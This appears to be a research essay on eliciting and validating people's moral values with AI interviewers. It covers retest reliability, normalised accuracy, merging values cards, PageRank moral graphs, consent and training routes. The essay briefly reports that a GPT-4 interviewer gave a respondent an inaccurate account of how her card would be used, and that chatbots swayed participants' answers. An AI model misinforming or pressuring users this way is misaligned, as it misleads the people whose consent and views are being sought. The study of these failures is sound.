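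reliability = (correlation of 1 and 2 × correlation of 2 and 3) ÷ correlation of 1 and 3

If the three correlations are 0.72, 0.72 and 0.65, the reliability is about 0.80, and the stability over each interval is 0.72 ÷ 0.80, or 0.90. Most of the inconsistency in this example comes from unreliable answers. With only two contacts, a researcher would have only the 0.72 correlation and couldn't tell how much of the shortfall from 1 was due to drift.

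The calculation assumes that errors on different occasions are unrelated, which isn't true when people remember their earlier answers. Researchers can reduce the effect of memory by changing the names and incidental details in a case, or by shuffling the facts as Keswani and colleagues did. For a values study, a reasonable plan would be to contact everyone after about two weeks and a random subset again after six months.

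### Who comes back

Some respondents drop out each time they are re-contacted. Of the 1,458 people Park and colleagues' recruitment firm counted as finishing the first round, 1,052 (72 per cent) finished the second. Keswani and colleagues lost far more. Of their 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed every attention check, 404 of those completed at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five.

Respondents who return are probably more conscientious than those who don't, and they may also answer more consistently. Suppose 72 per cent of respondents return and repeat 80 per cent of their answers. If the missing 28 per cent would have repeated only 65 per cent, the figure for everyone would be 76 per cent. In a values study, people could also stay away because they dislike their cards. A woman who told a chatbot about a pregnancy scare and then read a card that misdescribed her faith has little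 reason to talk to it again. If people like her stay away, the share of returning respondents who still endorse their cards will be higher than the share across all respondents.

Researchers can estimate part of this bias from the first contact. If the interviewer presents one case to everyone twice in that session, with different details, researchers can measure the consistency of people who later drop out as well as those who return. They can also compare how the two groups rated their cards. Paying respondents and keeping the second session short both encourage people to return. Park and colleagues paid $60 for the first round, including the two-hour interview, and $30 for the second, which did not repeat the interview.

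### Agents built from two-hour interviews

Park and colleagues at Stanford, Google DeepMind and other institutions ran the best-known test of how well an AI interview predicts a person's later answers. Their AI interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for a national study of American lives, with questions on topics including childhood, family, work, race and politics. The participants then took surveys and played games for real money. To build an *agent* for each person, the researchers put that person's interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as the person would.

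Because people don't fully agree with themselves, the researchers compared each agent's accuracy with its subject's own consistency two weeks later:

normalised accuracy = share of the person's answers that the agent predicts ÷ share that the person repeats

In 2024, they reported that agents running on GPT-4o reached a normalised accuracy of 85 per cent on the General Social Survey. Agents given only people's demographics scored about 70 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), which proposes ways to judge AI copies of people, cautions that the 85 per cent is not a raw rate of agreement. It also notes that the test covered questionnaires and set tasks, and did not measure whether an agent could pass for the person in conversation or keep resembling them over time.

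In 2026, Park and colleagues published a revision with agents rebuilt on Claude Opus 5.5. Participants repeated 79.5 per cent of their answers, and the interview agents predicted 69.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.87. Demographic agents predicted 60.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.76. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer to each question would have predicted 59.3 per cent.

The results by subject are less encouraging for recording moral values. The table's last column shows how much of the gap between the demographic agents and people's own consistency the interview closed.

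| Questions | Repeated after two weeks | Interview agents | Demographic agents | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and behavior | 85% | 80% | 65% | 75% |
| Self-descriptions, such as health and social class | 76% | 66% | 45% | 68% |
| Political attitudes and votes | 78% | 67% | 62% | 31% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 79% | 65% | 61% | 22% |

The two-hour interviews gave the model a great deal of information about people's circumstances but rather little about their moral opinions. Agents given people's other survey answers instead of the interview did slightly better on the moral questions, at 68 per cent. An interview focused on values might do better than one about a whole life, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

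Some of the agents' success may also come from guessing people's politics. The interview agents predicted which party participants supported about as consistently as participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. The agents' answers to political and social questions also correlated more strongly with ideology than real people's did (0.43 on average, against 0.26). If someone says she prays every morning, her agent may give typical conservative opinions, including some she doesn't hold.

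A related criticism of simulated respondents is that a model given only someone's demographics agrees more with a model given no information about the person than with the person. Tianyi Peng and colleagues found this, and Park and colleagues confirmed it, with agreement of 75 per cent with the uninformed model and 61 per cent with the person. When Park and colleagues gave the model both the interview and the survey answers, it agreed more with the person (73 per cent) than with the uninformed model (64 per cent). Rich information about a person can therefore at least partly overcome a model's tendency to answer like an average respondent.

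One result supports short records. Agents given a model's bullet-point summary of each transcript predicted 68.7 per cent of the survey answers, almost as many as agents given the full text. A values card is much shorter than those summaries and omits most facts about a person's life, so it might lose more accuracy.

Two things affect how much to trust these numbers. Everyone had the interview before first answering the surveys, so the study can't show whether the interview changed their answers. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops simulations of human behavior, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

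### Why a high ratio can mean little

Suppose respondents repeat 80 per cent of their answers at the second contact, and someone reading only their cards correctly predicts 68 per cent. The ratio is 0.85, but how good that is depends on how well a simple guess would have done.

normalised accuracy = 0.68 ÷ 0.80 = 0.85

If guessing the majority answer every time gets 64 per cent, its ratio is 0.64 ÷ 0.80, or 0.80. The cards added four percentage points to a method that requires no interviews. A more useful figure leaves out what the guess already achieves:

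share of the gap closed = (record − guess) ÷ (consistency − guess) = (0.68 − 0.64) ÷ (0.80 − 0.64) = 0.25

By this measure, the interviews provided a quarter of the improvement they could have. For Park and colleagues' revised study, the same calculation with the most common answer as the guess gives (69.4 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3), or 50 per cent, so those interviews did improve predictions substantially across the whole survey.

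People's consistency is a convenient benchmark but not a true limit, because a good record can predict someone's answer better than her own previous answer does. Suppose she says yes to a question 90 per cent of the time, and says no only when distracted. Two of her answers will match 82 per cent of the time (1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.82). A predictor that always says yes will be right 90 per cent of the time, giving it a normalised accuracy of 1.10. On a survey question about whether participants' mothers had worked while they were growing up, some of Park and colleagues' GPT-4o agents matched 97 per cent of the answers and had a normalised accuracy of 1.05.

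Respondents who answer carelessly also raise the ratio. If they repeat only 72 per cent of their answers and the cards still predict 68 per cent, the ratio rises to 0.94 even though the cards are no better. A study should therefore publish the three raw percentages as well as any ratio.

### Choosing the held-out cases

Held-out cases should be ones on which people disagree. If 95 per cent of people think that a chatbot shouldn't mock a grieving user, a predictor that guesses this answer for everyone will be 95 per cent accurate without any interviews, and interview records can improve its accuracy by at most five percentage points.

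Easy cases also make a good record's advantage harder to see. Suppose a test has six easy cases, where 95 per cent of people give the same answer, and four that split people 55 to 45. Guessing the majority answer is right 79 per cent of the time overall. A set of cards that predicts 70 per cent of answers to the divided cases, and only matches the majority guess on the easy ones, gets 85 per cent. On the divided cases alone, the scores would be 55 and 70 per cent, a gap of 15 points instead of 6.

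The kidney studies found that people are less consistent about divided cases, so researchers will need more of these cases to get a clear result. If 100 respondents judge ten cases each, and the cards and the majority guess make different predictions for a fifth of these judgments, a four-point lead in accuracy has a margin of error of about three points either way. The true margin would be wider, since ten answers from one person aren't fully independent. Researchers should also find the divided cases in a pilot with other people, because choosing them from the main study's answers would favour cases that happened to split that sample.

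A good test case divides people who share a party or religion. A case about abortion law may divide the country evenly, but anyone who can guess the respondent's party from her card will usually predict her answer. Suppose instead that a Christian student asks ChatGPT whether to leave medical school for missionary work against her parents' wishes. From the "Religious Adherence" card, a predictor would probably expect the woman in the abortion interview to want ChatGPT to encourage the student. But she had also said that she thinks of how others would feel, which the card left out. If she wanted ChatGPT to ask about the parents first, the wrong prediction would reveal the omission.

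Researchers can check whether a card does more than reveal someone's group by giving the predictor a card from another respondent with the same party, religion and age, and asking for the same predictions about the original respondent. If the stranger's card works as well as the respondent's own, the cards mostly capture what the group has in common and little about the individual. Such cards might still be useful for describing the public, but developers shouldn't claim that they record each person's values.

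A case must also be new to the respondent. Park and colleagues compared every survey question with every interview question, nearly 55,000 pairs, and dropped 27 survey questions that were too similar to an interview question. In a values interview, the interviewer improvises many questions, so researchers have to compare the cases with each transcript as well as the script. A case about encouraging a Muslim user to follow her faith would be new to most people but not to the woman in the abortion interview, who had already objected to the idea in her interview.

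### Profiles from a role-playing game

Some people can't describe their values well in an interview. In *Beyond Value Elicitation*, De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) tried to infer people's values from a role-playing game instead. Participants played themselves in a realistic setting while a researcher ran the story. They faced moral choices, discussed them with the other players and explained their actions. The researchers used tables to record each situation, the choice and what had influenced it inside and outside the game. ChatGPT-4o then wrote a narrative moral profile of each participant.

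To test the profiles, the researchers later gave participants a questionnaire about dilemmas that had not come up in the game. The model answered the same questionnaire using each person's profile, and the researchers compared the answers. They also compared several versions of the model. The version that predicted best was instructed to connect people's actions with their motives and with what they knew about the field.

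De Ninno and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Its design is worth copying because it tests a written account of someone's morals on cases that the account's author never saw. But the new dilemmas came from the same ethical domain as the game, so success on them wouldn't show that a profile applies in other domains. Comparing versions of a model can identify the best one, but a values study would also need to compare that version with simply guessing the majority answer and with how consistently people answer themselves.

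Games might also help with a weakness Park and colleagues found in interviews, which didn't improve predictions of how people would divide real money. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values lead to action when money or reputation is involved. Players in a game at least have to choose in front of other people, although their choices lack real consequences.

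### When a retest fails

A few mismatches are normal. If people have an 80 per cent chance of repeating each answer, they will change two answers in ten on average, and about one person in eight will change four or more by chance. Researchers should look more closely when a respondent changes far more answers than that, rejects her card, or judges several held-out cases in ways they would not expect from the card.

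When a respondent's later choices don't match the record of her values, there are three main explanations: the record was wrong, the value is unstable, or she has changed her mind after thinking about it. Each calls for a different response, but researchers usually can't tell which is right from her choices alone. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied more and more on the fact they cared about most as the sessions went on. These participants may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and stopped reading the other facts. The researchers concluded that studies need to collect people's reasons, which a values interviewer can do.

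The interviewer should ask about the reasons before it shows the respondent her old answers. Otherwise she may defend whichever answer is on the screen, as people did in the choice-blindness experiment. The interviewer can also ask her about the changed case again at the end of the session, with different details. The table lists the most useful patterns, with example questions that researchers would need to pilot.

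| What happens at the second contact | Likeliest explanation | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| She repeats her earlier answers, but the card mispredicts the held-out cases. | The record is wrong or leaves something out. | "What mattered most to you in this case?" Then check whether it is on the card. |
| Her answer has changed, and it changes again later in the session. | The value is unstable, or the case is hard for her. | "What makes this one difficult?" |
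| Her answer has changed, stays the same throughout the session, and fits her verdicts on the held-out cases. | She has changed her mind. | "Has anything led you to see this differently?" Then show both answers and ask which she stands by. |

A respondent's verdict can change between interviews even when her values haven't. Someone who cares about both honesty and kindness may go back and forth on whether to tell a friend that her novel is bad. The respondent's card could be accurate and still fail to predict her verdict, because it doesn't record which value should take priority. If she names the same two considerations each time, the researcher should keep them and add that she finds the conflict hard to settle. If she gives a different reason every time and doesn't recognise the earlier ones, the researcher should give the record little weight.

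The respondent's answer from before the interview is useful here too. If she rated a case 3 before the interview, 5 just after it and 3 again two weeks later, her underlying view may have stayed the same. The interviewer may have swayed her briefly, as the chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment did with participants, and drafted the card while the effect lasted.

People can invent reasons, so a good explanation doesn't prove that a respondent's change of mind was considered. A stronger test is to have her revise her card, then use the old and new versions to predict her verdicts on another set of cases. Suppose she now says that a chatbot should keep a teenager's confidence more often than she used to think, because her niece stopped asking anyone for help after a teacher told her parents. If that is a real change, the new card should also predict her verdicts better than the old one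 on cases about doctors and school counsellors. If neither card does better than the majority guess, the story about her niece doesn't explain her judgments, even if it is true.

Keswani and colleagues ask which preference an AI should follow when a person's preferences change, and allow that it may be neither the earlier nor the later one. The earlier answer is usually the better guide if the change came from tiredness or a misread question, but the later one should get more weight if the respondent has learned something and can say what it was. The researcher should keep both versions with their dates and her explanation, since she may change her mind again.

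## Turning checked values into training data

Approval and retesting leave researchers with hundreds of cards, many of which overlap or conflict. In their trial with 500 Americans, Klingefjord and colleagues merged cards that expressed the same value, asked participants which of the remaining values were wiser, and ranked the results. They left the last step, training a model on the ranking, for later. Each step can lose some of what a respondent meant. The "Religious Adherence" card from the abortion interview left out the woman's condition that the user be a Christian even before any of these steps.

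### Merging similar cards

To find earlier cards similar to a new one, the software compared only the lists of what people attend to and ignored the titles. A language model could then treat two cards as one if they met four conditions:

- Someone who followed one list would attend to exactly the same things as someone who followed the other.
- A person who had expressed one value would feel that the other card fully captured what they cared about.
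- The two cards had roughly the same level of detail.
- The people behind the cards would put any difference between the lists down to an oversight, and would agree to correct both cards.

These conditions are strict, but two of them are predictions the model made by itself about what people would say. When the researchers checked with participants afterwards, 95 per cent felt that the merged card represented them well.

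That figure has the usual weakness of approval rates. Also, the software held back a participant's own draft when it found a match, so people could hardly notice what the merged card left out. A better test would show each person the draft and the merged card, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which is closer to what they meant. If people split evenly, merging has lost little of their meaning. If 80 per cent choose their own draft, the model is merging cards that it should keep apart.

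The order of the interviews matters too, because the first person to express a value sets its wording. If an early respondent talks about loyalty to God and a later one about conscience before God, the later one may end up with a card about loyalty. Researchers can rerun the merging with the interviews in a different order and check whether they get roughly the same values. They should also keep every draft so they can undo a bad merge.

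Merging can also delete a disagreement. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rate criteria for chatbot answers and add their own. The researchers kept the full set, then made a short version with at most four compatible criteria for each prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in the full set called for relevant Islamic context, while another ruled out religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short version contains neither. Yet the two versions predicted how a crowd would order new answers about equally well, getting 75 and 76 per cent of pairs right. A developer who looked only at prediction would not notice that the disagreement over religious context had disappeared.

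### Asking who grew wiser

To settle conflicts between values, Klingefjord and colleagues asked which values were wiser rather than which had more supporters, because people learn and many may outgrow a popular value. By their definition, a person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if, after learning to choose by the first, they no longer need the second there. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against something else that matters.

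Few people could apply that definition to two cards on their own, so GPT-4 wrote stories about characters who moved from one value to another. It grouped cards that might be wiser or less wise versions of each other. For each story, it worked out what both values were really about, what the character had come to understand, and how the things they paid attention to had changed. In the parenting example, a character who wanted to instil discipline realises that curiosity can be a stronger source of achievement than discipline alone. The software chose three stories for each participant that were close to the participant's own value. Participants then judged whether each character had become wiser, and could answer yes, no or not sure.

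According to the paper, a majority of yes answers created a link from the less wise value to the wiser one. *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier account by the Meaning Alignment Institute, which ran the trial, describes stricter rules. The software discarded a link if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered. These rules matter because few people voted on each link. If all 500 participants judged three stories, they cast 1,500 votes, an average of at most 15 for each of the 100 links. If ten out of 15 people say yes, true support could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 85 per cent.

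GPT-4's role is a bigger worry. Klingefjord and colleagues warn that the stories make the process susceptible to model bias, and that nobody yet knows how much a convincing story can sway the vote. A participant who says yes to the parenting story agrees that the character learned something, but not necessarily that discipline is the lesser value, because the story also supplied the character's reason for wanting discipline.

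Researchers could measure the effect by having the model write each story in both directions and showing each version to a random half of the voters. Suppose 75 per cent say that a character who moves from discipline to curiosity has become wiser, and 65 per cent say the same of one who moves from curiosity to discipline. A simple majority rule would link the two values in both directions. Most of the apparent support for curiosity would come from people's readiness to accept a story of growth, and only the ten-point gap would favour curiosity itself. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from participants' conversations, which would help if participants had told those stories unprompted.

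### Ranking by PageRank

The researchers ranked the values in each context with PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised for web pages. A page ranks highly if other pages link to it, especially if those pages rank highly themselves. In the moral graph, a value ranks higher if it is wiser than values that are themselves wiser than others.

Suppose there are four cards, with links from A to B, from D to B and from B to C. Each card starts with one point and adds a share of the score of every card that links to it:

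score = 1 + 0.85 × (sum of the scores of the cards that link to it)

The multiplier of 0.85 is the usual setting. A card with several outgoing links would divide its score among them, but here each card has at most one.

| Card | Incoming links | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 |
| D | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 1 + 0.85 × (1 + 1) = 2.70 |
| C | 1 | 1 + 0.85 × 2.70 = 3.30 |

B has more direct links, but C ranks first because it inherits B's support. The researchers compare this to hiring for an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then asking those people the same question. This way, knowledge that few people have can still influence the ranking. In the trial, participants who had considered an abortion mentioned the value "Informed Autonomy" more often than any other. It climbed to the top of the ranking as the researchers counted more people's links, but slipped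 slightly in a count of direct votes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one subject.

In the example, nobody compared A or D with C, so C's lead assumes that someone who prefers B to A and C to B would prefer C to A. The researchers say this seems to hold for at least one step but needs more study. C's lead also depends on a single link. If eight of the 15 people who judged that link said yes, changing one of those votes to no would remove the link and drop C from first place to joint last. C also beats B only if the multiplier is above 0.5. At 0.4, B would score 1.80 and C 1.72. Developers should recalculate the ranking many times, leaving out a random part of the votes each time, and publish how often each winning card stays on top.

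### What the graph contained and how people judged it

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links. It contained only one small cycle, a chain of links that leads from a value through others and back to itself. The researchers ignored the links in that cycle and present the result as evidence that a representative sample of Americans can build a coherent graph. People do seem to have agreed on the direction of links more than chance would predict. But if GPT-4 tended to write stories that moved towards the value it ranked as wiser, and readers tended to accept them, the graph would be just as coherent and would reflect GPT-4's rankings. Testing stories in both directions would help here too.

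The paper reports an 89 per cent acceptance rate in the trial but describes it in two ways. The main text says that the researchers showed participants their own value with two neighbours from the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and that 89 per cent agreed their value had ended up in a fair position. Appendix A.4 instead reports that people who had expressed a less wise value endorsed the wiser one ahead of their own in 89 per cent of cases. It refers back to the main text, which describes only the question about fairness.

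These are different claims. Someone can lose an election, think the count was fair, and still believe the winner is wrong. The main text also refers to participants in general, while the appendix refers only to those whose value ranked lower. The safer reading is that 89 per cent thought their value's position was fair. The paper relies more on the stronger reading, citing people's endorsement of values wiser than their own as a sign that humans could check the moral reasoning of a more capable AI. A new study should ask "Is this position fair?" and "Would you rather ChatGPT followed this card than yours?" as separate questions.

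The comparison with Polis, the voting platform behind Collective Constitutional AI, has a similar limit: participants rated the process without having used a model trained on its results. One of the two Polis groups chose rules for a chatbot in general, and the other discussed the abortion question, starting from 25 first answers from the interview trial. The interview process got higher ratings, and 75 per cent of its participants said they had gained respect for the others. But the Meaning Alignment Institute itself expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike.

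### Two routes into training

Klingefjord and colleagues propose two ways to train on the graph. In one, a model writes several answers to a user's question. Software identifies the moral context, such as "when advising someone in distress", and retrieves the highest-ranked card for that context. A person or a language model then rates how well each answer follows the card, and the developer trains the chatbot on those ratings, as in RLHF. The software identifies the context again at every reply, because a user who began by asking for advice can start to panic.

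The other route uses the links directly. For a given prompt, a model writes one answer from each relevant card, and the developer pairs them so that the answer from the wiser card counts as the better one. A reward model learns to score answers so that the following probability approaches 1 for every pair:

P(first answer is better) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of first − score of second))

If the first answer scores one point more than the second, the probability is 0.73.

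The woman's "Religious Adherence" card would do badly on either route. On the first, the software would answer the girl's question with the winning card from the same branch, "Faith-Anchored Personal Growth", and raters would never see the woman's card. On the second, an answer based on her card would be the worse one in a pair, so the chatbot would learn to avoid the kind of answer she had asked for. That may be the right outcome if the other card really is wiser. But she should know that it can happen, and a developer who says her values helped shape the model should explain how they affected it.

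Both routes lose information. The first depends on retrieving the right card. If the software mistakes the girl's message for a factual question, the rater will judge the answers by a card about giving information. On the second, a link that eight of 15 people supported produces the same kind of pair as one that all 15 supported, unless the developer gives it less weight. The reward model may also learn from these pairs to reward length instead of wisdom, if answers from wiser cards tend to be longer.

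Small errors at each step add up. Suppose that merging preserves the meaning of 95 per cent of cards, the software retrieves the right card 90 per cent of the time, and the rater applies it correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the errors are unrelated, only about 77 per cent of ratings will reflect what respondents meant (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90).

Developers can check the ratings before they train on them. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) had about 600 Americans help write and vote on objectives for how a chatbot should handle mental health questions. Seven experts refined the objectives and wrote rules meant to achieve them. GPT-4o then scored 65 answers by the rules, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with the experts' ratings of how well the answers met the objectives. The researchers did not train a model, but a values study could make the same comparison with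 respondents rating the answers instead of experts.

The division of labour between the public and experts is also useful for cards. A respondent who wants ChatGPT to look for mentors is expressing a value, but she is also predicting that a mentor would help. Experts can test the prediction without overruling the value. The risk is that the public decides only what nearly everyone accepts and experts decide the rest. At least 96 per cent of the public supported each set of objectives, and Konya and colleagues suspect this is partly because people agree on objectives more easily than on policies.

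### What developers have trained so far

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) did produce a trained model. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults and told them that their rules would be used to train a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that training on principles could not meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

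The researchers used the votes to sort participants into two groups with different opinions, then scored each statement by multiplying the two levels of agreement:

consensus = share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree

A statement with 90 per cent support in both groups scores 0.81, while one with 95 per cent support in the first group and 50 per cent in the second scores 0.48, however large the first group is. The researchers accepted statements in descending order of score until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution Anthropic was then using. This put the cut-off at about 0.72. They combined similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

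They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and human raters found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine areas tested. It was also willing to explain why the moon landing was real, whereas the other model declined to answer.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the groups' support partly answers this, because a large group can't outvote a small one. But it protects only people who vote alike often enough for the software to recognise them as a group. If a tenth of each group rejects a statement that everyone else accepts, the statement still scores 0.81 and is included.

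A more basic gap is that Huang and colleagues did not measure how closely the model followed its principles. A year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely models trained this way follow specific principles. Huang and colleagues' process also included no guidance for handling conflicts between principles. Values cards and links address such conflicts in theory, but their usefulness in training has not been tested.

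According to the 2024 paper, training on a new, larger graph was under way, and the Meaning Alignment Institute's project page describes plans for a large synthetic graph. Later in 2024, the institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. To make its training data, a model worked out what to attend to in various difficult questions and wrote answers to match. WiseLLama-8B marks which parts of an answer a value inspired, which makes its claims about its values easy to inspect. But the training conversations were synthetic, and the institute does not describe them as drawing on the 500 interviews.

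No paper accompanies the model, although Klingefjord had promised one in the grant proposal *Wise AI*, along with an evaluation by crowd workers. The grant's final report gives no results and refers readers to the institute's newsletter.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked chatbot answers and explained their choices. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and the company adopted some of them. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with participants, as member checking would have required, so its interpretation may not match what they meant. OpenAI presents the criteria in *CoVal* as a tool for diagnosing models and does not report training on them.

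Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes the discussions might inform Claude's constitution, the values it trains Claude to have and the behavior it tests. One session led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Misaligned behavior fell markedly on several internal tests, though Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the effect came from simply pausing. In this experiment, engineers tried an idea that experts had suggested, which is quite different from training on a record of what each person values.

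As of October 2026, no developer appears to have disclosed training a model on values that an AI elicited in interviews, so there is no public example of how a developer would check such data.

### Consent to training

A person who agrees to an interview has not automatically agreed to let developers train a chatbot on their answers. Huang and colleagues explained the purpose at the start. The Meaning Alignment Institute also made it clear enough in 2023, when it invited its newsletter's readers to help "democratically fine-tune ChatGPT's values". But a good notice doesn't help if the interviewer later contradicts it, as GPT-4 did when it told the woman that her card wouldn't guide interactions with all users. When someone asks how developers will use the card, the software should send a fixed, accurate answer word for word.

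Researchers should ask for consent before the interview and again at the end, when respondents can see the card. Respondents don't know beforehand what they will say, and few people who sign up to discuss a chatbot expect to describe a pregnancy scare. The second time, researchers should ask separately for permission to keep the transcript, publish the card, merge it with other people's, and train a model on the result. They should also explain that other participants may judge the card less wise, and that developers may then use it as an example of what to avoid. Respondents who refuse should still be paid in full.

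Withdrawal becomes harder over time. Before researchers merge the cards, they can delete a respondent's card. Afterwards, they have to rebuild the merged card from the other people's drafts and remove the respondent's votes. After training, removing one person's influence may require training the model again. Respondents need to know the last date they can withdraw completely. Researchers should also report how many people refuse to let their contributions be used for training, because those people may be the ones who distrust AI most.

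### A release checklist

Before training, someone has to decide what to do with each card. The table lists suggested rules that researchers could adopt and publish before they see the results.

| What the checks found | Decision |
|---|---|
| The respondent's own words support every line, she still endorses the card at the second contact, and she has agreed to training use. | Accept |
| The card omits a condition or something else she said she attends to. | Return it to her with the missing words restored |
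| A line rests only on her agreement with the interviewer's suggestion. | Return it with an open question about that line |
| She prefers her own draft to the merged card. | Undo the merge, then accept her draft if it passes the other checks |
| Her view changed during the interview. | Return both versions, and accept one only if she can say why she stands by it |
| The card predicts her verdicts on divided held-out cases no better than the majority guess. | Return it, and exclude it if a revised card does no better |
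| The card relies on something a chatbot can't do, such as seeing the user's face. | Return it and ask what an AI should attend to instead |
| She objected to the card and the interviewer pressed her until she agreed. | Return it, and exclude it if she doesn't reply |
| She refused training use or has withdrawn. | Exclude |
| The developer considers the value unsafe to train on. | Exclude, and publish the reason and the number of such cards |

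Under these rules, the card from the abortion interview would go back to the woman for several reasons. When a card fails in more than one way, the strictest resulting decision should take precedence.

Exclusions can also distort the collection. Suppose 40 of 100 cards come from religious respondents, and the checks exclude 30 per cent of those cards but only 10 per cent of the others. The religious share falls from 40 to 34 per cent. The interviewer may have served religious people worse, or the checkers may have misunderstood them. Either way, the remedy is to interview more religious people with a better prompt, because giving extra weight to the remaining cards would not restore the values that the checks removed.

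### Letting respondents judge the model

The checks described so far test the records people supplied. The last test is whether those people recognise their values in the trained model's behaviour.

*CoVal* comes closest to such a test. Of the original participants, 685 returned to rank new answers to prompts they had seen before, and 297 new people joined them. People preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. But a language model had produced the new answers by rewriting an old one, with one version written to fit the criteria, so the study could test whether written criteria predict people's preferences but not whether a model learns them.

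For a values study, the developer should train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they learn from the cards, as Huang and colleagues did with their constitutions. Respondents then see both copies' answers to questions that appeared in neither the interviews nor the training data, without being told which copy wrote which answer. They choose the answer that better respects what they care about, and say whether either is unacceptable. The answers should be similar in length. A third copy, trained on a list of principles that people had voted for, would show whether the interviews justified the effort. With 400 respondents making one choice each, a result of 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about five points.

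The average preference is not enough to judge the trained model, because the ranking places some people's values below others'. Suppose that 70 per cent of respondents have cards near the top, and that 70 per cent of this group prefer the trained model, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. Overall, 61 per cent prefer the trained model, but most people whose values ranked lower would rather have the untrained one. People who never took part should judge the answers as well, because the chatbot will affect them too.

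When a respondent rejects an answer, researchers should ask a separate rater whether the answer follows the card that the software retrieved for it. Suppose the model advises a frightened Christian girl to consult her conscience, and the woman from the abortion interview objects. If the advice follows the card, the training worked, and the researchers should recheck how they wrote, merged or ranked the cards. If it doesn't, the retrieval or the training failed, and interviewing more people won't fix it.
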